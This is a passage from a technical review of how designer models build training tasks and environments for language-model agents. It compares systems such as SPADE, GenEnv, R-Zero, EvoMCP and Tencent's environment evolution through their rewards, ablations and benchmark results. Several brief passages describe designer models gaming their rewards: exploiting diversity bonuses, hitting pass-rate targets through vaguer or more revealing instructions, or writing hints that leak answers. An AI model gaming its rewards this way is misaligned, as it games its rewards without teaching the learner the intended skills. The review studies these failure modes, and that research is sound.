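*SEAL* (Hu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) diagnoses every turn of a rollout but does not change the tasks. In one example, a learner has to find the price of a flight from Rivermist to Stonebrook. It guesses the airport codes, gets an error that no route is available, and tells the user there is no direct flight. It should have looked up the codes and tried again.

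SEAL uses fixed rules instead of a language-model judge. The rules check, for example, whether the learner made a tool call when it needed one and whether the database ended up in the right state. The resulting labels determine which hints the learner sees in later training, such as advice to resolve a missing prerequisite before retrying. They also determine how strongly GRPO learns from each rollout, through a multiplier between 0.5 and 2 on the rollout's advantage. The verifier doesn't change, and the learner gets no hints during testing.

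On the multi-turn part of BFCLv3, Qwen2.5-7B scored 14.0% before training, 30.75% after ordinary GRPO and 40.25% after SEAL. Hu and colleagues also tested the two uses of the diagnosis separately:

| Hints | Weight of each rollout | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Equal | 34.75 |
| Chosen from the diagnosis | Equal | 34.50 |
| Fixed | Set from the diagnosis | 35.50 |
| Chosen from the diagnosis | Set from the diagnosis | 40.25 |

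Either use alone made almost no difference, but together they added 5.5 points. This may be because better hints turn some groups of failures into mixed groups, and the weights can affect only mixed groups. But each score comes from a single training run, so the apparent interaction could partly be luck.

Fixed rules apply labels consistently. In an audit of 60 labels, an AI assistant acting as a second annotator agreed with the rules on 57, though this doesn't replace a human check. Even a correct label may describe only a symptom. In the flight example, the rules can detect the wrong result, but they have no label for guessing an airport code. A language model could read the rollout and identify the guess, but it might also invent a plausible explanation.

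### Does the diagnosis identify the cause?

Kang and colleagues repeated their analysis ten times. Three of the four capabilities appeared every time and the fourth appeared eight times. This shows that the diagnosis is stable, but it could still be wrong, because a language model can make the same mistake every time. They also repeated only the labelling, with the same list of capabilities, so no repetition could find a cause missing from the list.

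Comparing successes with failures removes some false explanations, but differences between tasks can still mislead. A long task gives an agent more chances both to skip a check and to fail for some other reason, so skipped checks will be more common in failures even if they do no harm. Comparing successful and failed rollouts on the same task would remove this problem. The definition of a capability provides another test, since no successful rollout should lack an action that success requires. In the refund example, five successful rollouts lacked the check, so either the labels were wrong or the check wasn't always necessary.

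A language model diagnosing an agent's failure can also mistake a consequence for the cause. Suppose an airline agent misreads a price, the payment fails repeatedly, and the agent runs out of turns before it reaches the customer's second request. The model might correctly report that the agent didn't finish both requests, but practice at finishing requests wouldn't help because the agent would still misread the price.

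An experiment on the rollout could distinguish between the two explanations. A researcher would return the environment to the point just before the suspected mistake, give the agent the correct price, and let it continue several times. Other runs would start from the same point with either a reminder to finish every request or no help. If only the correct price raises the pass rate, misreading the price caused the failure. The environment must be able to return to an earlier state, which most simulated environments can do by replaying the same actions.

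Even a correct diagnosis might not make training more effective, and testing that requires a different control. One group of learners would train on environments designed for their own weaknesses, and a second group on environments that the same designer wrote for a different learner's weaknesses. Both groups would need the same number of environments, the same tools, similar pass rates and the same arrangement of adapters. Researchers would then measure each capability separately on new tasks. If the diagnosis matters, learners should gain more from their own environments than from another learner's, and practice in checking preconditions, for example, should mainly reduce failures to check preconditions.

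Neither TRACE nor EnvHarness makes this comparison. TRACE compares its targeted environments with Agent World Model's, but the two sets differ in tools, data and difficulty as well as in targeting. EnvHarness compares reshaped environments with the originals and with other generators' environments, but not with wrappers written without a diagnosis. Hiding the mug makes the task harder for almost any learner, so a lower pass rate afterwards doesn't show that EnvRigger has found a weakness specific to this learner.

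## What happens when the designer is trained along with the learner?

TRACE, EnvHarness and the other systems that diagnose weaknesses keep the designer fixed, so a designer that misjudges what the learner needs keeps misjudging it. An alternative is to train the designer too, rewarding it based on how the learner does in its environments. PAIRED did this with small networks that laid out mazes. Recent systems use language models, which can write questions, tool-use tasks or whole programs, but also have many more ways to earn the reward without teaching the learner anything.

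### Models that set their own questions

The simplest systems of this kind work on single questions. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one language model proposes coding problems, such as predicting what a short program will output, and then tries to solve them. Running the code gives the right answer, so no person has to supply it. The model's reward for proposing a problem is one minus its success rate at solving it, so a problem it solves in one attempt out of eight brings a higher reward than one it solves half the time.

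Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, train two models, a Challenger and a Solver, which start as copies of the same base model. Their questions come without a program that can check the answer. Instead, the Solver answers each question several times, and its most common answer counts as correct. If *m* is the share of answers that agree with it, the Challenger's reward is

1 − 2|*m* − ½|.

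The reward is 1 when five answers out of ten agree and 0 when all ten do. But answers can agree and still be wrong, and if eight of the ten contain the same mistake, training reinforces it. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), which adapts the method to questions about images, argues that this reward measures only how confused the Solver is. It doesn't show whether a question gives practice in a particular skill, such as using a tool.

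*Tool-R0* (2026) applies the same scheme to tool use, and deduplicates and cross-checks the tasks before the solver trains on them. In their review of this work, Liu and colleagues report that R-Zero and Tool-R0 both did better with two separate models than with one model in both roles, and that R-Zero stopped improving after a few rounds.

### A simulator that aims for a 50% success rate

*GenEnv* trains a designer to write tasks for agents. The designer is a 7-billion-parameter model that produces batches of related tasks, each with instructions, any tools the learner may use and a way to check the result. The learner is another 7-billion-parameter model. If it succeeds on a fraction *p̂* of a batch, the designer's reward is

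exp(−β(*p̂* − 0.5)²),

where β sets how quickly the reward falls as the success rate moves away from 50%.

Training fine-tunes the designer on tasks it has already written, giving more weight to those that earned higher rewards, and skips every batch where the learner's success rate is outside 40–60%. The learner trains on the new tasks with GRPO, and its valid rollouts are added to a growing pool so that it doesn't forget earlier tasks.

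The learner's success rate on generated tasks started at 13.8% and then stayed between 40% and 60% for most of training. The initial rise doesn't prove that the designer adapted, because a learner improving on unchanged tasks would produce the same rise. Better evidence comes from a comparison with an untrained designer. Both designers wrote new tasks throughout training, but the trained one led to a validation score 12.3% higher. On the same function-calling test, the trained designer also beat a fixed set of tasks from the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.458 to 0.438, even though the fixed set contained 3.3 times as much synthetic data.

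The learner's average score on five benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 53.6. Only part of that gain can come from the designer, because the learner also trained on an ordinary dataset used by every method in the comparison.

### SPADE: one model in two roles

In SPADE, the designer writes a complete program with its own hidden state, rules and verifier, in the same format as the word-guessing game. Liu and colleagues use a single language model as both designer and learner, and switch between the roles by changing the prompt. A round of training on games goes like this:

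1. **Write.** The designer receives a skill to test, a document from a collection of 15,000 mathematics and science texts, and earlier environments on which a hint helped. It writes a new game in Python.
2. **Check.** The system starts the game and tries a few actions. If the game crashes, the designer tries again, up to five times.
3. **Write a hint.** The same model reads the game's code and writes a few sentences that give the main insight but not the exact answer.
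4. **Play.** The learner, which never sees the code, plays the game 16 times with the hint and 16 times without it.
5. **Train the learner.** It trains with GRPO on the plays without the hint. It stays on the same set of 24 games for four training steps, which makes 64 such plays per game.
6. **Train the designer.** The designer's reward for each game then updates the same weights that the learner uses.

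Sharing weights makes training less stable, so the researchers compute advantages separately for each role and count the designer's examples more heavily, since they are much rarer. They don't report results for two separate models, so it is unclear whether the finding from R-Zero and Tool-R0 applies here.

### Regret measured with a hint

The hint replaces PAIRED's second agent. Hint-based regret is the learner's average return with the hint minus its average return without it. In one game, the hint revealed almost the whole sequence of probes the learner needed, and the average return rose from 0 to 1. In an audio game, the hint narrowed the search to a range of settings, and the average return rose from 0.30 to 0.65.

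Liu and colleagues distinguish three cases. If the learner succeeds only with the hint, regret is high and the game is at the edge of the learner's ability. If it succeeds with or without the hint, it has mastered the game and regret is low. If it fails either way, the game is too hard for it or impossible, and regret is also low, as in PAIRED.

The measure depends on what the hint contains. In the word-guessing game, a hint that listed the four possible words would guarantee a win without a search through the whole dictionary. The regret would be high at first and would disappear with practice as the learner memorised the list, but knowing those four words is useless anywhere else. Each play starts from its own random seed, so the hint usually can't reveal the answer to a particular game, but it can reveal anything that stays the same across seeds.

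A hint can also mislead. Measured regret was negative for long stretches of training with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, and it stayed positive only for the 30-billion-parameter model.

### The reward that the designer actually gets

The designer's reward in these experiments is mostly not regret. It combines two scores:

reward = 0.4 × (regret score) + 0.6 × (difficulty score).

The regret score rises from 0 to 1 as regret goes from 0 to 0.15 and stays there, and negative regret counts as 0. The difficulty score is 1 if the learner wins between 40% and 60% of its plays without the hint. Outside that band, it falls in a straight line and reaches 0 at win rates of 15% and 85%. In games that are simply won or lost, the formula gives these rewards:

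| Win rate without hint | Win rate with hint | Regret | Regret score | Difficulty score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

The third row is the ideal case for regret, yet it earns less than the fourth, where the hint makes no difference. A game that the learner wins half the time by luck would belong in the fourth row. The mixture makes sense for GRPO, which gives no training signal on a game the learner never wins. But it makes SPADE's designer more like one that aims for a target win rate, as in *GenEnv*, than the name "hint-based regret" suggests.

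The regret score is also noisy. Suppose the hint doesn't help, and the learner wins half its plays with or without it. There is still a 19% chance that the 16 plays with the hint will include at least three more wins than the 16 without it, which is enough for the full regret score. Games that give partial credit should produce less noise.

### What the equilibrium result assumes

Liu and colleagues prove a result about a simpler game in which the designer's reward is regret alone. They make three assumptions:

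- The designer builds only valid environments.
- With the hint, every policy earns the best return that any attainable policy could earn without it.
- For any policy, there is an attainable policy that does as well without hints as the first does with them, on every environment at once.

An attainable policy is one that training could produce within a fixed budget. Under these assumptions, if the learner uses a single policy at a Nash equilibrium, hints no longer help it, and it does as well as any attainable policy could on every valid environment, including those the designer never builds.

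The proof has two steps. First, the designer's reward at an equilibrium must be zero, because a learner with regret on its training environments could do better by switching to the policy in the third assumption. Second, if regret remained on some other environment, the designer could increase its reward by building only that one.

The second assumption is very strong, because it means even a poor player follows every hint perfectly. The smaller models' negative regret shows that real learners don't. The proof also treats the hints as fixed, so it doesn't cover a designer that learns to write environments whose hints give away too much. Nor does the theorem cover the mixed reward. As with PAIRED, nothing guarantees that training reaches an equilibrium.

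### Results on eight benchmarks

The researchers tested the learner on eight benchmarks that the designer never saw: two years of a mathematics competition, graduate-level science questions, programming problems and four categories of generated reasoning puzzles. They compared SPADE with two fixed sources of environments: a pool of games that the same model had written before training, and RLVE, a collection of 400 hand-built environments.

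| Model size | Before training | Fixed pool from the same model | RLVE | SPADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 38.9 | 39.9 | 42.5 | 44.1 |
| 8B | 49.8 | 51.0 | 53.8 | 55.5 |
| 30B | 50.2 | 51.4 | 53.0 | 58.3 |

Most of the 8.1-point gain at 30 billion parameters came from the reasoning puzzles, which resemble the training games. The four puzzle categories improved by 13.2 points on average and the other four benchmarks by 2.9. The science score rose from 70.4 to 75.8, so some of the benefit carried over to quite different questions. The competition mathematics scores rose by only about one point.

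In a separate set of runs, the designer wrote tool-use environments, each with simulated tools, a database and three to five requests that arrive one at a time. The 30-billion-parameter model's score rose from 62.0 to 75.9 on ACEBench-Agent, from 49.0 to 54.7 on the multi-turn part of BFCL, and from 49.0 to 52.6 on τ²-bench. The researchers compared SPADE's results only with other systems' published scores. They didn't train the same models on a fixed set of tool-use environments, so the results don't show how much of the gains came from training the designer.

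### Which parts matter

For the games, Liu and colleagues removed parts of the system and trained the 30-billion-parameter model again:

| Source of environments | Designer trained | Documents | Memory | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SPADE | Yes | Yes | Yes | 58.3 |
| No documents | Yes | No | Yes | 53.5 |
| No memory | Yes | Yes | No | 53.2 |
| Fixed pool written by GPT-5.5 | No | Yes | No | 53.0 |
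| Neither designer training nor memory | No | Yes | No | 40.5 |

Only the run without documents and the run without memory differ from the full system in one way. The last run drops two things. The GPT-5.5 run changes the model that writes the environments, fixes the pool in advance, and drops both the memory and the designer's training, so we can't tell which of these changes lowered the learner's score by 5.3 points.

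The most direct evidence that training the designer helps comes from two runs that differ only in whether the designer trains. The run without memory, where it does, scores 53.2, and the last run, where it doesn't, scores 40.5. No run removes only the designer's training from the full system. Both roles also share weights, so part of the 12.7-point gap might arise because practice at writing games improves the model, even if the games themselves are no better.

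The score of 40.5 is also well below the model's 50.2 before any training, whereas training on the fixed pool from the same model raised the score to 51.4. Drift may explain the difference. The model wrote the fixed pool once, with its original weights. In the last run, it kept writing new games while training to play them changed its weights, and no reward kept its designs from getting worse.

The averages use each run's best checkpoint on these same eight benchmarks, which favours runs that peak early and then decline. The runs without documents and without memory peaked around step 111 of 400, and the GPT-5.5 run around step 175. SPADE peaked at step 303 and continued to perform well, so its advantage at the end of training was larger than the gap in the table.

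The designer's games also changed during training. At first, 25% of its physics games had an opening message that contained the formula the learner needed, and this later fell to 5%. The share of games that the learner won between 20% and 80% of the time rose to about a third. The rest were still too easy, too hard or invalid.

### Why the designer needs outside documents

Without documents, SPADE's designer kept writing the same maze. Its diversity score (the Vendi score divided by the number of environments) was 0.04, compared with 0.68 for the full system. An untrained designer with documents scored 0.70, so the variety comes from the documents, and training the designer has little effect on it.

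A designer without documents can draw only on its own weights and its memory of past environments. Rewarding it makes its successful designs more likely, and it then gets those designs from memory as examples to vary. If it starts to favour one kind of maze, it will therefore see and write more mazes of that kind.

The way SPADE computes advantages may keep the designer repeating the same game. The designer's advantage for a game is the game's reward minus the average reward for games that test the same skill. If all eight games for spatial reasoning are the same maze, they earn about the same reward, so every advantage is close to zero. The designer then gets almost no signal to change, even after the learner has mastered the maze.

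Rewarding variety directly does not reliably keep a designer from repeating itself. Liu and colleagues cite experiments by Hamish Ivison in which a designer without documents also ended up producing a few nearly identical programs. When Ivison added rewards for diversity, the designer learned to exploit them. Outside documents kept its programs varied for the longest time. Each new document changes the designer's subject, and the designer can't influence which document it gets.

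### Is a good solver also a good designer?

Using one model for both roles makes most sense if models that are better at solving environments are also better at designing them. In *Environment Duels*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested for this link without training any of the designers. Nine leading language models each wrote ten environments, with a hint for each. All nine then played all 90 environments from four random seeds, with and without the hint. After seeing how the others had played, each model revised its environments once, and the models played them again.

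The researchers gave each model three scores. Its solve rate is how often it wins without hints. Its difficulty score is how often all the models fail in its environments without hints. Its hint lift, which is hint-based regret averaged over nine learners, is how much its hints raise the models' success rate.

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were the best solvers, but neither ranked above fourth for the difficulty of the environments it wrote or above seventh for hint lift. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a smaller model, wrote the hardest environments. Qwen3.8-27B, which ranked fourth as a solver, wrote the most useful hints.

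Hints from the strongest models turned 17.7% of the weakest solvers' successes into failures, while hints from other models did so at most 7.7% of the time. Weaker models tended to name the trap and the right move, while the strongest described the underlying mechanism and left the solver to work out what followed from it. Weak solvers given such a hint committed early and failed after a median of 13 actions, whereas without it they had won by exploring slowly, in a median of 20. Regret measured with a hint therefore depends on both the environment and whether the hint suits the learner.

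Hard environments were difficult to write. The tasks were meant to be ones that capable solvers would fail without the hint, but solvers passed 84.9% of the time before the revision and 78.5% afterwards. The revision improved the hints more, raising their average lift from 6.3 to 13.4 points. Jin and colleagues suggest that the strongest solvers revise their environments least, but across all nine models the correlation between solve rate and the change in pass rate was 0.10, indistinguishable from zero.

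The designers also repeated one another. Eight of the nine used rules based on parity (whether a number is odd or even), and eight used modular arithmetic, though the instructions mentioned neither. Two independently wrote games about diagnosing a coolant loop with unreliable instruments. Adding more designers can therefore only partly replace outside documents.

### Three broken environments

Jin and colleagues audited an environment at a given seed if all nine models failed there, either with the hint or without it. This happened in three of the 360 cases. Two language models read the code and the rollouts, and a person reviewed the cases separately. All the reviews found all three cases invalid, so the researchers left them out of the scores.

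In all three cases, the language models found a winning sequence of actions, so an oracle solution would have passed. But both environments were unfair. One hid the delivery deadlines until after the deliveries. The other, which accounted for two of the cases, stated a temperature rule that didn't match its code.

The delivery environment exposes a weakness in hint-based regret. None of the nine models won without the hint, and eight won with it. A designer rewarded for regret would have received almost the maximum reward for an environment that withheld information the player needed. SPADE's difficulty score offers some protection against this, because the designer receives at most 0.4 when the learner never wins without the hint.

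The audit covered only cases where every model failed. It would have missed a faulty environment that at least one model won in each condition, so three in 360 is not an overall error rate.

### Do hard environments teach more?

The final experiment in *Environment Duels* trained a learner. Four of the models wrote 200 environments each, and a separate copy of Qwen3.8-27B trained on each set with GRPO, without hints. The researchers compared the average gain on five benchmarks with the hint lift that the untrained learner had shown on each author's environments in the duel:

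| Author | Learner's hint lift in the duel | Average gain from training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17.5 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 10.0 | 1.3 |
| Inkling-Small | 10.0 | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 5.0 | 0.1 |

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash ranked first of the nine models for difficulty, but the learner learned almost nothing from its environments. GPT-5.6 Sol's environments produced the largest gain, and its hints helped this learner most, although they were among the least useful to the nine solvers as a group. The value of a designer's environments may therefore depend on the learner. If so, a single ranking of designers would be a poor guide to choosing one for a particular learner.

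This evidence is thin because it comes from four authors and one learner. Each hint lift rests on 40 pairs of plays, so the lifts of 17.5, 10 and 5 points correspond to net gains of seven, four and two wins. If gains had nothing to do with hint lift, the two rankings would still agree by chance one time in 12. GPT-5.6 Sol is also a stronger model than the other three, and its environments may have been better in ways that hint lift doesn't measure. Repeating the experiment with several learners would show whether the best author changes from one learner to the next.

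### Changing the tasks without training the designer

*EvoMCP* (Gao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trains the learner, Qwen3.6-27B, but not the designer, a stronger model called Qwen3.8-Max. Before each round, the designer receives a new report on the learner's failures, adapts existing tasks to those weaknesses and demonstrates how to solve the new tasks. The learner trains by imitating 2,400 demonstrations per round. The tasks use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting language models to tools.

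The comparison learner trained for the same number of steps but saw the same original demonstrations in every round. Before training, the learner scored 36.9 on Toolathlon, 56.7 on MCPMark and 61.0 on MCP-Atlas.

| Benchmark | Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolathlon | Fixed | 40.8 | 40.8 | 39.8 |
| Toolathlon | Adapted | 46.6 | 50.5 | 53.4 |
| MCPMark | Fixed | 57.4 | 57.4 | 58.2 |
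| MCPMark | Adapted | 60.6 | 64.5 | 66.9 |
| MCP-Atlas | Fixed | 65.8 | 67.2 | 67.2 |
| MCP-Atlas | Adapted | 68.4 | 71.3 | 73.6 |

The fixed data stopped helping almost at once, while the adapted data produced gains in every round. Some of this difference would appear with any new tasks, targeted or not. In the first round, Gao and colleagues also tried a designer that wrote new tasks without seeing the learner's results. The learner trained on these tasks scored 2.0 to 4.4 points lower than the one trained on targeted tasks. They did not repeat this test in later rounds, where the advantage over fixed data was largest.

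The larger problem is that the reports on the learner's failures came from the same benchmark tasks that were used to score it. The designer was in effect preparing the learner for a test the designer had already seen, so the results don't show how well the learner would do on other tasks. The learner also lost some ground during training. Of the 302 MCP-Atlas tasks that stayed the same throughout, by the end of the second round it solved 65 that it had failed before training, but failed 34 that it had solved.

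## Should difficulty depend on the current learner?

Gao and colleagues kept their learner improving by writing new tasks based on its latest failures. Agents also learned more from EnvHarness's targeted environments than from untargeted ones, and SPADE's designer did better than static pools. Researchers at Tencent disagree with this approach in *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents*, arguing that tasks built from one model's failures reflect that model's habits and become scarce as the model improves and fails less often. They instead propose making environments harder without running the learner.

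### Difficulty and weakness

The Tencent researchers describe a rollout as a series of steps. At each step the agent faces a scenario, such as a web server that won't start, and applies a skill, such as reading the error log. If learner θ is pursuing goal *g*, the difficulty of a step is

*d*θ = −log *p*θ(scenario | *g*) − log *p*θ(skill | scenario, *g*).

A rollout's difficulty is the sum of its steps' difficulties, so it can rise through more steps, less familiar scenarios or rarer skills.

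This measure still belongs to one learner. To get one that doesn't, the researchers replace the learner's probabilities with those of a reference distribution, which represents how common each scenario and skill is in the world at large. They suggest that a language-model agent could estimate it by searching the web. A learner's weakness at a step is its excess difficulty over the reference:

weakness = max(*d*θ − *d*reference, 0).

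In the invented example below, each probability covers the scenario and the skill together, and the logarithms are natural ones.

| Step | Reference probability | Learner's probability | Reference difficulty | Learner's difficulty | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the error log | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Correct a file permission | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.92 | 2.30 | 1.39 |
| Rebuild a damaged index | 0.02 | 0.02 | 3.91 | 3.91 | 0 |
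| Write a test script | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.30 | 0.69 | 0 |

This learner's weakness is correcting the permission. Rebuilding the index is the hardest step, but it is equally rare for every learner, so it isn't a weakness of this one in particular.

The formula measures the probability of one particular sequence of steps, which can differ greatly from the probability of success. If a task has a thousand equally good solutions, each may be improbable even though the task is easy. The researchers report no values of the formula in their experiments. They use it to choose what to edit, and they measure the results with ordinary pass rates.

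They also use it to argue that failure-driven designers mostly find cases where the agent chooses the wrong skill in scenarios the original tasks already contain. That fits a designer that only patches the mistakes it sees, but a designer could also put a diagnosed weakness into a longer task or an unfamiliar setting.

### Making an environment harder, one generation at a time

Each generation starts from the last accepted environment and goes through two loops. The first produces a plan and the second carries it out:

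1. **Extract.** A language model writes out the sequence of scenarios and skills that the environment requires.
2. **Edit.** It changes the sequence in one of three directions. A length edit inserts steps, a scenario edit replaces a scenario but keeps its skill, and a skill edit replaces a skill.
3. **Review.** Another model checks the plan against a rubric and sends it back until it passes.
4. **Build.** A modifier changes the instruction, files and tests to match the plan.
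5. **Verify.** The environment goes through the oracle, empty-attempt and quality checks, and the modifier repairs it if it fails any of them.

Suppose the task is to find the cause of a crash by reading a server's log. A length edit might require the agent to merge logs from three machines first. A scenario edit might move the same search to a database, and a skill edit might replace the text log with a memory dump. The system tries the three kinds of edit in random order, and a lineage ends only when all three fail.

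A setting called evolution effort restricts each edit to one scenario–skill pair (low) or one continuous stretch of the sequence (high), or leaves it unrestricted (max). Over 15 generations, high and max effort drove the pass rates of Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Hy4 preview to zero. Low effort did not, perhaps because edits kept changing the same pair and sometimes undid one another. The researchers chose high effort. An unfair task would also produce a pass rate of zero for every model, and the oracle check can't rule out unfairness.

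A single length edit lowered Claude Opus 5's pass rate by 7.1 points, compared with 4.7 for a scenario edit and 4.0 for a skill edit. The reported average drop of 4.8 points per edit over 15 successive length edits is harder to accept. It implies a total drop of 72 points, but the researchers kept only seed environments that Claude Opus 5 solved at most half the time, so its pass rate could fall by at most 50 points.

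That filter also means that the method depends on a model's pass rate from the start. The model is just not the learner.

### A scheduler that watches the learner

A new learner would fail every rollout on the later generations, so the researchers' scheduler starts with the earliest generation instead of sampling from the whole lineage at random. It runs eight rollouts on an environment and moves on to the next environment if more than six pass. Otherwise the learner stays on the same environment. When the learner finishes a generation, the scheduler moves on to the next one.

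This is a demanding rule. A learner with a true pass rate of 50% has a 3.5% chance of moving on after any group of eight. At 75% the chance is 37%, and at 90% it is 81%. The rule also has no way to skip an environment, so an environment that the learner never solves would hold up its whole lineage.

The learner therefore has no say in what the designer writes, but its pass rate decides what it trains on and when.

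### The comparison on Terminal-Bench 2.1

The researchers compared their method with two others. For the ensemble method, they took two or three environments that the learner had failed and merged them into one harder environment, then merged the resulting environments in the same way. For co-evolution, they collected the learner's weaknesses from its failed rollouts and had the designer write harder environments around combinations of them. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the environments, and each method had the same total number.

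Two Qwen3.6 models trained with GRPO for 200 steps. The table gives each method's best score on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

| Method | 27B model | 35B model |
|---|---|---|
| Environment evolution | 71.5 | 64.9 |
| Co-evolution | 62.9 | 55.1 |
| Ensemble | 60.0 | 52.8 |

The gaps of 8.6 and 9.8 points over co-evolution are large. The researchers tested a checkpoint every ten steps on this same benchmark and reported the highest score. This inflates all the scores but probably doesn't explain the gaps.

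The choice of baseline is a bigger problem, because the researchers built the co-evolution method themselves and refreshed its tasks only every 50 steps. They mention neither a scheduler for those tasks nor a test of whether their difficulty suited the learner, which TRACE and EnvHarness both include. If a combination of weaknesses was too hard, the learner would have gained nothing from training on it with GRPO until it improved by other means.

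So the winning method's lead may come from how the designer wrote the tasks or from the order in which the learner trained on them. The researchers compared their scheduler with random order only for the first 50 steps, during which more groups of rollouts had mixed results under the scheduler. They don't report the final benchmark score under random order.

### Ordering tasks by the learner's results

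*RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest evidence on ordering, because people wrote all 400 of its environments and the learner had no influence on their content. Each environment generates problems at numbered difficulty levels. In the sorting environment, for example, a higher level means a longer list.

Training starts at level 0. When the learner solves at least 90% of the problems at the highest level in use, the system adds the next level. It drops the lowest level once the range grows too wide. Each environment has its own range of levels.

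In experiments on sorting and multiplication, a fixed range of difficulty levels 0–1 eventually stopped producing any training signal because the model had mastered it. A range of 0–100 continued to produce some signal, but most of its problems were unsuitable. Adapting the difficulty to the model kept the share of useful problems highest.

Zeng and colleagues then trained four models on 256 environments at once. After 400 steps, the highest level in use ranged from 0 in some environments to 12 in others. Adaptive training did better than a fixed range of 0–20 for all four models. The fixed range was a weak baseline, since at least 38% of its problems were above any level the adaptive runs reached. But a better fixed range would have to differ by environment, and nobody would know the right ranges in advance.

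This supports the Tencent scheduler more than it supports environment evolution as a whole. Zeng and colleagues designed the levels so that anyone who can solve the harder problems can also solve the easier ones, which a language model's edits don't guarantee. They also tried having language models write the environments, and found it hard to maintain quality without human help.

### Writing tasks from the learner's failures

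Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *CoEvolve*, tested whether the learner should influence the writing of new tasks. Their system looks for three signals in the learner's rollouts: a task it used to solve and now fails, a task with mixed results, and an unusual pattern of actions. A language model reads those rollouts, explores the same environment further and writes new tasks based on what it finds.

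They trained a 4-billion-parameter model and averaged its scores on AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps, and the multi-turn part of BFCL. The average was 43.3 with a fixed set of synthetic tasks, 45.4 when the language model also explored without guidance, and 49.4, about four points higher, when the learner's signals guided the exploration.

Removing only the first signal, forgotten tasks, lowered the score to 45.2, which cancels the whole benefit. A designer that gets no information about the learner can't detect forgetting, but it could guard against it more easily by replaying old tasks. The experiment doesn't include that alternative.

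*From Failures to Learnable Worlds* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) added a useful control, in which environments were chosen only because the learner had failed in them. The agents search houses for an object. A language model proposes measurable reasons for failure, such as the share of the route that the agent must walk before the object comes into view. The system keeps the reasons that predict failure well, then moves objects, changes starting points or builds new houses to match them. It trains the agent on the resulting environments where two or three of five rollouts succeed.

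| Agent | Before | Random environments | Hard environments | Targeted, one round | Targeted, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DD-PPO | 82.1 | 82.3 | 82.4 | 85.4 | 85.6 |
| Uni-NaVid | 51.6 | 46.6 | 53.1 | 54.5 | 55.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 41.0 | 40.7 | 41.8 | 43.7 | 44.3 |

The first round of targeting beat hard environments by one to three points for every agent. Part of this gain comes from selecting environments of moderate difficulty, which was not done for the hard sets. DD-PPO reached 84.4 with targeted environments that were not selected this way, though there were six times as many of them. For Gemini, which learned from one worked example in its prompt, the gain is about six of 300 episodes.

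Two of these three agents had the same main weakness, long routes with the object out of sight, which also complicates the claim that failures are specific to one model.

### Do the failures run out?

Whether a learner runs out of failures to train on depends on where the designer looks for them. Failures will become rare if the designer keeps testing the learner on the original tasks, but testing it on its newest and hardest tasks can supply failures for the next batch. In *CoEvolve*, the number of signals fell by about a quarter during training, from 269 to 204, so many still remained. Failures also change. *RoboCoEvo* (2026) reports that as a robot's policy improved, programs written around its earlier failures stopped covering its current ones.

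Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran a longer test in *FrogNano*, training a 4-billion-parameter coding agent in five rounds. Before each round, a language model wrote about 300 tasks and revised them until the current agent succeeded in roughly half its attempts. The agent's score on SWE-bench Verified started at 39.4% and rose to 49.1%, 53.1%, 56.7% and 59.1% over the first four rounds.

The fifth round produced weaker gains, much as the Tencent researchers would predict. Kim and colleagues repeated the round with a stronger language model as the designer and a lower target, accepting tasks that the learner solved at most half the time. The score reached 61.5%. Bug fixes fell from 85% of tasks in the first round to 41%, and more tasks asked for new features or faster code. The learner still had plenty to learn, so either the designer or the target seems to have limited the earlier gains.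 Because Kim and colleagues changed both together, it isn't clear which.

One of their examples shows a different risk in using the learner's pass rate to guide task design. They kept a task's code and tests fixed and changed only its description. The learner never solved the task when the description left out how to treat the ends of an interval, solved it half the time when the description was precise, and always solved it when the description named the faulty method. A designer can therefore reach its target pass rate by making instructions vaguer or more revealing, without changing the skill that the task requires.

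### Are the failures specific to one model?

*Skill2Env* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) made tasks harder using one fixed model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. If the model scored above 0.7 on a task, the designer studied its rollout and made the parts it had handled easily more difficult. After two rounds, a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, got full marks on 15.4% of 500 tasks, down from 48.4%. Tasks adjusted to one model's performance were therefore much harder for another model too. Some of the drop may come from longer lists of requirements, since full marks means meeting all of them.

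Figures from Gao and colleagues allow a similar check. When their designer adapted tasks to the learner's failures, the learner's failure rate rose from 24.5% to 45.3%, a factor of 1.85. The failure rate of the stronger model that demonstrates the solutions about doubled, from 10.3% to 21.1%. By the Tencent definition, much of the difficulty the designer added was general rather than specific to this learner.

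This weakens both sides' arguments. Tasks written from a model's failures depend less on the model's habits than the Tencent researchers fear, but they also target its weaknesses less precisely than designers of such systems hope.

Xu and colleagues also tested whether hardening tasks improves training. They fine-tuned the same Qwen model on 500 successful rollouts by DeepSeek-V4-Flash from each stage. Its average score on seven benchmarks was 40.6 with the original tasks, 42.5 after one round of hardening and 42.9 after two, so most of the gain came from the first round. The designer never updated the tasks as the learner improved. Because the learner imitated another model's successes, it could learn even from tasks it would always have failed, unlike a learner trained with GRPO.

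### A comparison that would decide the matter

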